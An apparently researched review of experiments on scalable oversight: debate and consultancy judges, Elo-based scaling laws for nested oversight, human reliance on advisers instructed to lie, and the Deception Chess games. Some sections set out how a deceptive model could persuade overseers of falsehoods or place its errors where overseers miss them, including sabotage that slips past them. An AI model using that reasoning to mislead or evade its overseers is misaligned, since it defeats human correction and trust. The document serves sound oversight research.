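A single critique worked about as well as the full exchange. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the shorter version cost about two cents per problem, compared with six for the full debate. Replacing the critic in that pairing with a second consultant, which solved the problem separately and defended its own answer, did not significantly improve the judge's score, so the benefit of the critique did not come simply from giving the judge more text.

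Further rounds may be more useful during training or with a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. The judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training continued without a critic, but its performance stayed stable for much longer with one. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers based the reward on the correct answers.

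Letting the solver reply to the critic did not improve results further with the normal judge. But when the researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the reply made both the judge and the trained model more accurate. A single critique may therefore be enough only if the judge can do much of the checking itself. The researchers note that a weaker judge may be realistic in this case, because developers could use one generation of models to train the next.

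The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from one pair of expert models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

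### Predicting success from a skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often an overseer succeeds from the general ability of both sides. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is G and the rating of the system it oversees is H, the overseer wins with probability

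1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then had models play four games against each other and gave each model two more ratings per game, one for its skill as the overseer and one for its skill against the overseer.

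The researchers expected skill at a game to follow a three-part curve as a model's general ability increases. Skill would be flat at first, because a model below some level of ability cannot play properly, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once further ability no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game roughly matched this shape. For the oversight games, they fitted a straight line or added flat sections where the data supported them.

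The slope of the line shows how much skill at the game rises with each extra point of general ability. If the overseer's slope is steeper, oversight becomes easier when both sides improve equally. The table describes the slopes and gives the estimated success rate when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of general ability on skill | Success at a 400-point gap |
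|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | Helps both sides, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Helps the overseen side more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Helps the overseer, with little effect on the other side | 9.4% |

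These rates are for nested oversight, a chain of contests in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that made this overall chance highest.

Whether extra steps help depends on which side the game favours. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, and the final system is 400 points more able than the first overseer. If the game favours neither side, oversight in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, and the chance that both succeed is about 6%. But if the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able,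 a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the two smaller steps succeeds 76% of the time, and the chance that both succeed is 58%.

At this gap, the estimated 51.7% for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would score by guessing. The rates for the other games are much lower, but a random player would almost never win those games. Judges did, however, improve with general ability on three of the four question sets.

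The rates are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data and that each successfully overseen model can be trusted at the next step. They also treat the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more likely.

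The games leave out much of what real oversight would involve. The researchers instructed the models to act as opponents rather than training them to. The faults in Backdoor Code were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Containing an AI in a story is very different from securing a computer system. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what users like, which may not match the skills an overseer needs. No people played the games, so the curves cannot show where a human overseer would fall.

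It is also uncertain whether the gap matters most. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that how badly training misled a judge depended more clearly on the judge's own ability to recognise right answers than on the gap. However, the 12 combinations of models were too few to separate the two explanations. If the judge's own ability matters most, a good judge could remain useful as the models it oversees improve, but if the gap does, the judge would have to improve along with them.

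## Advisers that argue for wrong answers

Someone who uses the same model repeatedly may learn how far to trust it, but a person judging a single debate cannot. People can learn little from repeated consultancy, because the consultant is wrong half the time and its past answers don't help predict whether its next one will be right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) set an adviser's accuracy at 100%, 50% or 0% and measured whether people's reliance changed to match, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

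### Five conversations with the same adviser

The researchers wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The questions were meant to be hard, and 90 students who tried them without help were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

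Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and published their hypotheses and planned analyses before each one. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a text chat and answered those five again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and it was allowed to lie. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the fourth used GPT-5.

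In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
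|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | Person unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | Person unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | Person confident and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | Person confident and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | Yes | Person confident | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The third experiment had 420 participants, but 217 of them saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth had 386, of whom 123 acted as human advisers and another 123 took their advice.

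In the first experiment, 61% of people followed an adviser that they knew had been wrong four times in a row. Part of that figure reflects uncertainty, since people without a firm opinion may switch for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues put the chance of such a switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance averaged 40%, so the adviser's arguments account for only about 21 of the 61 percentage points. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people followed the always-wrong adviser as often as the always-right one.

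These two experiments took place at different times, so the third assigned feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder by having the adviser always defend the wrong answer on the fifth question, which the participant had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Anyone who switched gave up a right answer and so over-relied on the adviser. With feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .35), so the adviser's record had no detectable effect.

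After feedback had confirmed four of the adviser's answers as right, its first wrong answer led 67% of people to abandon a right answer they had been almost certain of. Without feedback, 38% did. Feedback had the opposite effect when the adviser was always wrong, cutting its success from 48% to 21%. With about 50 people in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. Feedback therefore protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but makes them more likely to be misled by one that is usually right.

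Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose trust rather than gain it. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, but acceptance was already near 90% without feedback, so it had little room to rise. The third suggests that people who are confident enough to resist the model at first do trust it more after its answers are confirmed right. In the fourth, too, people followed GPT-5 on 74% of first questions and, after it had been right every time, on 90% of comparable last questions, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

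People did not need a conversation to learn an adviser's record. Among those who saw only a hint naming an answer and received feedback, 25% followed a source that had been reliable and 6% followed one that had been unreliable. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

### Judging an adviser without an answer key

A person who never learns the right answers can still notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose the person is right on a share pH of two-option questions and the adviser on a share pM. If their errors are independent, they agree on a share

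½ + 2(pH − ½)(pM − ½).

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser that is always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

A person with 90% accuracy would soon notice an adviser that was always wrong, because they would usually disagree with it. A person who is right half the time would agree with the adviser about half the time however accurate it was, and the participants were close to that level. The researchers also arranged for the adviser to agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, which removed this clue altogether. People who know more about a subject may therefore do better without feedback than the experiments suggest.

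How often a model agrees with a person can also mislead them about its reliability. In the earlier example of a person with 70% accuracy and a model with 80%, the two would agree on 62% of two-option questions if their errors were independent. If all the model's errors fell on questions the person also gets wrong, they would agree on 90%. The model would then look much more reliable to this person, although its accuracy would still be 80%.

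People can learn more about an adviser from some kinds of advice than from a choice between two options. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned, without any feedback, which advisers were good. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is plainly unreliable, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year.

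Participants in the new experiments noticed some falsehoods. In the early conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

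Participants' opinions of the adviser reflected its accuracy somewhat better than their decisions did. In the second experiment, they estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. In the first experiment, where they had feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice. Overseers' stated trust in a model may therefore poorly predict what they will do when it disagrees with them.

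### When the truth has an advantage

If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, people might reach good decisions without judging the adviser. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record could not explain the result. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

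The persuasive advantage of true claims over false ones grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Over that range, the estimated chance that people who were right would adopt the model's wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance that people who were wrong would accept a correction fell only from 83% to 77%.

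Even so, the estimate implies that most people who were right and 90% confident would give in. Only about 12% of first answers were both right and given with at least 90% confidence, because participants were that confident in 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. The share would presumably be higher on subjects that people know better, since the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

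It is also unclear whether truth itself caused the advantage. The models could generally answer the questions correctly, and they may argue better for answers they would have given anyway. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions the model would have answered wrongly. The models also abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations where it was false. Without these conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never abandoned an assigned answer in 702 conversations, so people may not get this kind of help from newer models.

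### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, other participants served as advisers under the same instructions as the model. The people being advised did not know whether their adviser was a person or an AI, though 94% of those advised by GPT-5 guessed correctly. Across all conversations, people ended up with the assigned answer 83% of the time when GPT-5 argued for it and 65% when a person did. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates were about 71% for GPT-5 and 48% for human advisers.

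The next table divides the fifth conversations by whether the adviser's claim was true. The last two columns give the signal detection measures used earlier for advice, calculated from the acceptance rates. A negative bias means a lean towards accepting the advice.

| Adviser | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
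| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

People who talked to GPT-5 were about as bad at telling right advice from wrong as people who saw only the advice, but they tended to accept the advice, as the judges in the COVID-19 consultancies did. Participants seemed better at judging human advisers, but the difference in how much being right helped each kind of adviser could be due to chance (p = .27).

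A good record made people only slightly more likely to follow human advisers. People followed 51% of those who had always been right and 45% of those who had been right half the time, compared with 90% and 55% for GPT-5. One likely reason is that the human advisers often did not understand the answers they were defending. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which their assigned answer was true, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. Feedback might confirm that such an adviser had been right, but the adviser's explanation gave people little reason to expect the next answer to be right too.

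### When feedback is missing

These results suggest that people reduce their reliance on a bad adviser only if they can learn that it was wrong, which overseers of a stronger model often cannot do. If a model recommends a business strategy, the outcome may take years to appear and depend on many other things. If it drafts a contract too long to check, a flaw may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Looking up information is not a reliable substitute for this feedback, since the people who checked GPT-4's answers on the web became more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

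An overseer could get feedback by mixing in questions with known answers. This would expose a model that is wrong about equally often on every kind of question. It would be much less useful against a model that answered the test questions correctly and misled the overseer on the others. The third experiment suggests that a good test score would then make people trust the false answers more.

Feedback also did not show people why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, participants with the always-wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Someone who suspects a gap in a model's knowledge might keep using it for other subjects, which would be a mistake if the model were deliberately deceiving them.

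Participants had no money at stake, and conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. Professionals with more time and more at stake might be harder to mislead. But they would also face models with better arguments than GPT-4.5's, on questions where they might have no firm opinion.

In a simulation by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, outcomes were worst when human and model accuracy were both low, and human accuracy mattered more than model accuracy. However, the simulation assumed that people cannot be fooled.

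### Deception Chess

In late 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is a major topic, tried a more demanding test. A weak chess player faced a stronger opponent with help from three advisers who were stronger still. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose. The player knew that some advisers were lying but not which ones. The game was meant to resemble a person asking several advanced AIs for help with a problem that the person cannot solve alone.

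Ideally, the opponent would nearly always beat the player and nearly always lose to the advisers. Zane, who organised the games in *Deception Chess* (2023) and was the honest adviser in the first, could not find participants far enough apart in skill for this. The player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900, and the advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program, Komodo 12, which Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. At the midpoints of these ranges, the Elo formula gives Alex alone roughly a 9% chance against Komodo and an adviser about 85%.

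Alex won the first game, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to earn trust, and the program made several serious mistakes before he could do much damage. He once invented a danger to Alex's queen to discredit a move that the honest adviser favoured. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. Alex also sometimes didn't follow the honest adviser's suggestions. The honest adviser believed that one sacrifice would win, but everyone else distrusted it and Alex played a different move.

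Alex concentrated on judging the moves more than on working out who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky. He could often recognise a good suggestion he would not have thought of himself, which is the ability human oversight relies on. He doubted this would still work if the gap in skill were much larger.

In the second game, the gap in skill was larger. The player was new to chess, while his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The program, Komodo 10, had an official rating of 1400. The player misread chess notation, made at least one move by mistake and was short of time. He followed a liar's advice to capture a rook and lost his queen, although the honest adviser had insisted that the move was a terrible blunder. The program won 12 moves later. Afterwards the player said he was sure that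 the adviser he had followed was lying, and he correctly identified the other liar with 90% confidence. The player in the first game had won despite misjudging his advisers.

Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games is compatible with almost any success rate (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%). The games also differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and the gap in skill, so nobody can tell which of these changed the result. Neither player had a comparison game without advisers or with only honest ones. Alex might have won without any help because the program played so badly, and the beginner might have lost even with three honest advisers.

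Forum readers disagreed about whether the second player's confusion spoiled the test. Some argued that it belonged in the test, because a person taking advice from far more capable AIs would also be confused and short of time. Zane replied that such a person would at least understand the goal. A chess player also gets some feedback that an overseer may lack, because the effects of a bad move are often visible on the board soon afterwards. Alex, for example, noted who had recommended the moves that left him in trouble.

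Short tests on single positions avoid that feedback and are quicker to repeat. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) posted two positions and played both an honest and a deceptive adviser in each. In one, readers could question the advisers, who did not respond to each other. A reader who questioned both chose the deceptive adviser's move with 75% confidence. It left him about two pawns behind, while the honest adviser's move would have kept him about two pawns ahead. Willis thought the reader would have discovered the disagreement if he had asked the honest adviser about the deceptive one's main claims. The reader doubted that he could have found the flaw himself in a real game.

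## How the design of an experiment limits what it can show

The two chess games differed in too many ways to compare fairly, and the larger experiments differ from one another almost as much. The table lists the design choices that matter most. The model's lead is its accuracy when working alone minus the overseers' unaided accuracy.

| Study | Overseers | Model's lead | How often the model is wrong | Unaided answers | Feedback | Main baseline |
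|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts | 0 to 18 points | 33% to 43%, its own errors | Same people, other questions | After every question | Each party alone |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Freelancers | About 2 points over people using the web | 25%, its own errors | Recorded first | None described | Model's answer without research guidance |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowd workers | 7 points over a vote | 12%, its own errors | Separate group | None described | Model alone |
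| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Crowd workers | 19 points over a vote | 31%, its own errors | Separate group | None described | Model alone |
| Shi and colleagues | Crowd workers | 3 points over a vote | 35%, its own errors on tasks picked for difficulty | Separate group | None described | Better party alone |
| Jones and colleagues | Undergraduates in the first experiment | Large (people near 50%) | 0%, 50% or 100%, set by the researchers | Recorded first | Some groups only | Expected rate of chance switching |
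| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts | Inferred from benchmark rankings | One side always wrong, assigned | Recorded first | None, one session each | First answer, and consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker or equal models | Varies with the judge | 50%, assigned | Separate run | None | Judge answering alone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | 9 to 50 points | 26% to 40%, its own errors | Separate run | None | Same model defending its answer without a critic |

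The models in these studies either made honest errors or defended answers that the researchers had assigned. None decided for itself when to mislead its overseers. In *Deception Chess*, people played the dishonest advisers and chose when to lie.

### How the error rate changes the result

Suppose an overseer ends up with the right answer on 80% of the items the model gets right and 45% of the items it gets wrong. If the model is right half the time, final accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5%, which beats the 50% from always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 90% of the time and the overseer is equally skilled, final accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 45% = 76.5%, far below the 90% from always accepting the model's answer.

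Let a be model accuracy, q₁ the overseer's accuracy where the model is right, and q₀ the overseer's accuracy where the model is wrong. Oversight beats deference only if

a / (1 − a) < q₀ / (1 − q₁).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25, so oversight helps only if the model is right on fewer than about 69% of items.

This condition also explains why routing can work even when the model is more accurate than people overall. The threshold for unaided individuals checking Gemini's uncertain sentences was about 68%. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of those sentences, so people could improve on it there.

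The model's error rate can reverse a comparison between two kinds of help. Suppose an explanation makes the overseer in the example more trusting, which raises q₁ from 80% to 90% and lowers q₀ from 45% to 15%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, final accuracy rises from 76.5% to 82.5%. With a model that is right half the time, it falls from 62.5% to 52.5%. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would recommend the explanation after a study with the first model and reject it after a study with the second.

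### Assigned sides and natural errors

Experimenters learn much more about how people handle wrong answers if they make half the answers wrong than if they make a tenth wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in q₀ from 45% to 60%, they need about 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group. That takes about 340 judgements per group if half the answers are wrong, but about 1,700 if a tenth are.

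Assigning sides can make oversight look better than it is. A judge who always defers to the AI scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. Assignment also spreads wrong answers evenly over easy and hard questions, while a model's own errors tend to fall on hard ones. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant defended a wrong answer it would have chosen itself than when it defended wrong answers in general, and they suspect that the questions were harder. When the consultant was right, letting it choose its answer made little difference to the judges' accuracy. A value of q₀ measured with assigned falsehoods is therefore probably too high even for honest mistakes. The researchers add that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for falsehoods.

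If an experiment uses a model's natural errors instead, the errors are realistic and always deferring to the model is a strong alternative, but people judge few wrong answers. Average accuracy then depends mostly on how often people accept right answers, so the experiment may miss a useful improvement in catching errors. Raising q₀ from 45% to 60% adds 7.5 points to final accuracy if the model is wrong half the time, but only 1.5 points if it is wrong a tenth of the time.

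Researchers could measure q₁ and q₀ with assigned sides and then recalculate final accuracy for a more realistic error rate, but this works only if people respond to each answer the same way at both error rates. Recchia and colleagues point out that assigned sides cannot test whether people become less careful because they know a model is usually right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback changed how often they followed the adviser.

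An experimenter could instead collect a model's own answers, show people equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and weight the results to match the model's actual error rate. This would give enough data on real errors. But participants would still see more errors than ordinary users do, and might become warier if they noticed.

### Letting the model choose its side

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Training rewards it for convincing a non-expert, and after training, users accept the answer it picks. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model with hidden aims must defend them to earn the highest reward.

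This could work even if the non-expert is a poor judge. In a toy model based on Roger's, each argument gets a score for how convincing it is. Scores average 0.1 for the true side and −0.1 for the false side, with random variation (standard deviation 1) that the consultant cannot predict. A judge who compares one argument from each side picks the truth only about 56% of the time, but a consultant that maximizes its expected score always defends the truth.

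Judges' accuracy in a single session may therefore understate how useful their verdicts would be for training. The debate and consultancy experiments in the table cannot show whether it does, because none of them involved training a model on the judges' verdicts.

A commenter on Roger's post objected that true answers may have no such advantage in consultancy. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, a plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the person would see both proofs and have to choose. If the false side is more convincing on some question, a deceptive consultant that can choose its side will defend the false one every time, while a consultant assigned a side at random would defend it only half the time.

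Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate with very capable AIs, but said that when this starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, true claims were barely more persuasive than false ones when people had no firm opinion, which gives the objection some support. A small average advantage for true claims is enough in the toy model, but only because the consultant cannot tell which falsehoods will succeed.

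Kenton and colleagues used the name for a simpler test in which nobody trains the consultant and the judge still makes the decision. Recchia and colleagues also used a version without training and note that Roger's original would be harder to beat.

One of the researchers who had used assigned sides defended the practice in a reply to Roger, saying it was meant for comparing methods of supervision and not for answering real questions. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, judges could score 90% by accepting every answer, and differences between methods would be hard to see. The researcher added that real overseers might concentrate on likely errors, which would push the error rate among the answers they check back towards half. The routing rule for Gemini's sentences had this effect.

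The reply also argues that to judge open consultancy fairly, it should be compared with open debate, where the model chooses its answer and an opponent attacks it. This seems right, because otherwise one method is tested on more wrong answers than the other.

### Errors chosen to escape notice

A deceptive model can also choose which questions to lie about. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items, and its honest errors are split evenly between subjects the overseers know well and unfamiliar ones. The overseers correct 80% of the errors on familiar subjects and 10% of those on unfamiliar ones, so q₀ is 45%. If q₁ is 80%, final accuracy is 64% + 9% = 73%.

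If the model makes the same number of errors but all of them are on unfamiliar subjects, q₀ drops to 10% and final accuracy drops to 64% + 2% = 66%. The model's accuracy is the same as before, and the overseers are no worse at any subject.

When a model's errors are rare, average accuracy barely falls even if overseers miss many more of them. If the model is wrong on 2% of items and overseers go from missing 55% of its errors to missing 90%, final accuracy falls only from 79.3% to 78.6%. The missed errors could include the few acts of sabotage that matter most.

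The q₀ measured on honest mistakes is therefore at best a rough upper bound on how well people would catch a capable adversary. A clumsy adversary might be easier to catch, for example if it defends an absurd answer. A model also needs information about the overseers' weaknesses to exploit them, but one trained on their verdicts could get it from the errors they let through.

An experiment that assigns falsehoods at random tests how well a model can argue for them, but not how well it can choose which ones to tell. Experimenters could get closer to the adversarial case by telling the model which errors people missed in an earlier round and letting it choose where to lie in the next one. They could also report q₀ separately for each subject and focus on the lowest value.

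### Hidden texts and missing expertise

When experimenters create a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge, they can remove the gap by letting the judge read the text, and use the result as a ceiling. Kenton and colleagues say that matching this ceiling would be strong evidence for debate, but debate did not reach it in their experiments.

Hiding a text from judges is an imperfect way to simulate a lack of expertise. Elasky and colleagues note that some of debate's success with hidden texts may come from finding the right passage, which is easier than checking an argument. Software can also confirm that a quotation is genuine, but it usually cannot confirm a step in a legal or medical argument.

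Crowd workers are a more natural substitute for future experts who face a model that knows more than they do, since crowd workers already know less than the model about many subjects. But an expert can often check part of an answer, while a layperson may not know what to look up, so experts would probably have a higher q₀. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* acknowledges that experts could produce very different results, especially on graduate-level science.

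Crowd workers may also have used AI for answers that were meant to be unaided. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help on the robot tasks, but the other instructions they checked did not specify whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows what raters used. If some of them asked a chatbot, their errors would resemble the model's, and the experiment would understate how much people can add.

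### One person or a vote

Replacing individual answers with a majority vote raised unaided accuracy by 5.5 points in the first wave of the Gemini experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the rise was 6.4 points, from 43.5% to 49.9%. A comparison between a model and a majority vote is therefore weak evidence of how one person would do, and overseers often work alone.

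Voting also affects q₁ and q₀ differently. If three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

If p is 80%, the vote is right 89.6% of the time, but if p is 45%, it is right 42.5% of the time. Three copies of the overseer in the example would be better at keeping the model's right answers and slightly worse at correcting its wrong ones. This assumes that all items within each group are equally hard. In practice, voting helps on any two-option item that most people get right and hurts on the others. On the SHADE-Arena sabotage transcripts, the vote scored 42.2%, compared with 43.8% for individuals.

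The number of voters can distort a comparison between groups. Shi and colleagues found that old ratings in their data for one set of questions gave the unaided group 7.26 answers per question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups. The larger vote was more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On CulturalBench, their software also discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but under 0.1% of answers from people with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks there. The researchers corrected both problems before publishing.

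### Recording unaided answers first

Recording people's answers before they see advice shows who changed their answer, but writing down an answer can also change how a person uses the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on a wrong AI if they had to make their own decision first. Studies that record a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance among people who see the model's answer immediately in their work. Experimenters could measure this effect by asking only a random half of participants for a first answer.

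Overseers may also know or guess what the model would say without being shown, which Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful model is trustworthy can expect it to say yes, and may lean towards believing it before any debate or other check begins. Most debate experiments leave this out because the judge does not know which side the model would have chosen.

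### Older models and imperfect answer keys

All the models in the table are older than the strongest ones in use in late 2026, some by more than three years. OpenAI has retired GPT-4.5, the adviser in most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A reader can put a newer model's accuracy into the formula for final accuracy, but would also need new values of q₁ and q₀. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes and defend their remaining mistakes more convincingly, which would lower q₀. People have also had more practice with AI since the earlier studies, and it is unclear whether this makes them more careful or more trusting.

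More accurate models also make the experiments harder to run. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty possible test sets, and the most common reason for excluding one was that models had nearly solved it.

As a model's errors become rarer, mistakes in the answer key matter more. Suppose a model is right on 98% of yes-or-no items and the key is wrong on 2%, with the two kinds of error independent. The model will appear to be wrong on 3.9% of items, and half of those apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. Where the key is wrong and the model is right, an overseer who overrules the model will count as having corrected it. Shi and colleagues accepted test sets whose keys were at least 90% accurate. By the same calculation, a key that was exactly 90% accurate would account for about a fifth of Sonnet's apparent errors.

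### What a study should report

Studies should report model accuracy, along with the overseers' accuracy on items the model gets right and, separately, on items it gets wrong. Readers can then work out what the final accuracy would be at a different model error rate, and see whether a method helped people catch errors or only made them trust the model more. Each figure needs its own margin of error, because the overseers' accuracy on items the model gets wrong is often based on far fewer judgements than their average accuracy.

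When a study gives people advice from a model, it should split the results by whether that advice was right. Shi and colleagues split theirs by whether the model was right when tested alone, but its advice in a given session could differ from its answer alone. Their method shows whether people can still correct the model's original answers, but it is a less direct measure of how people respond to bad advice.

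Studies should also report the gain over whichever of the human or the model is more accurate alone, which requires knowing the overseers' unaided accuracy. With a model that is right half the time, the overseer in the example scores 62.5%, which is 12.5 points higher than if they always deferred to the model. But if the same person would have scored 70% without the model, using it lowered their score by 7.5 points.
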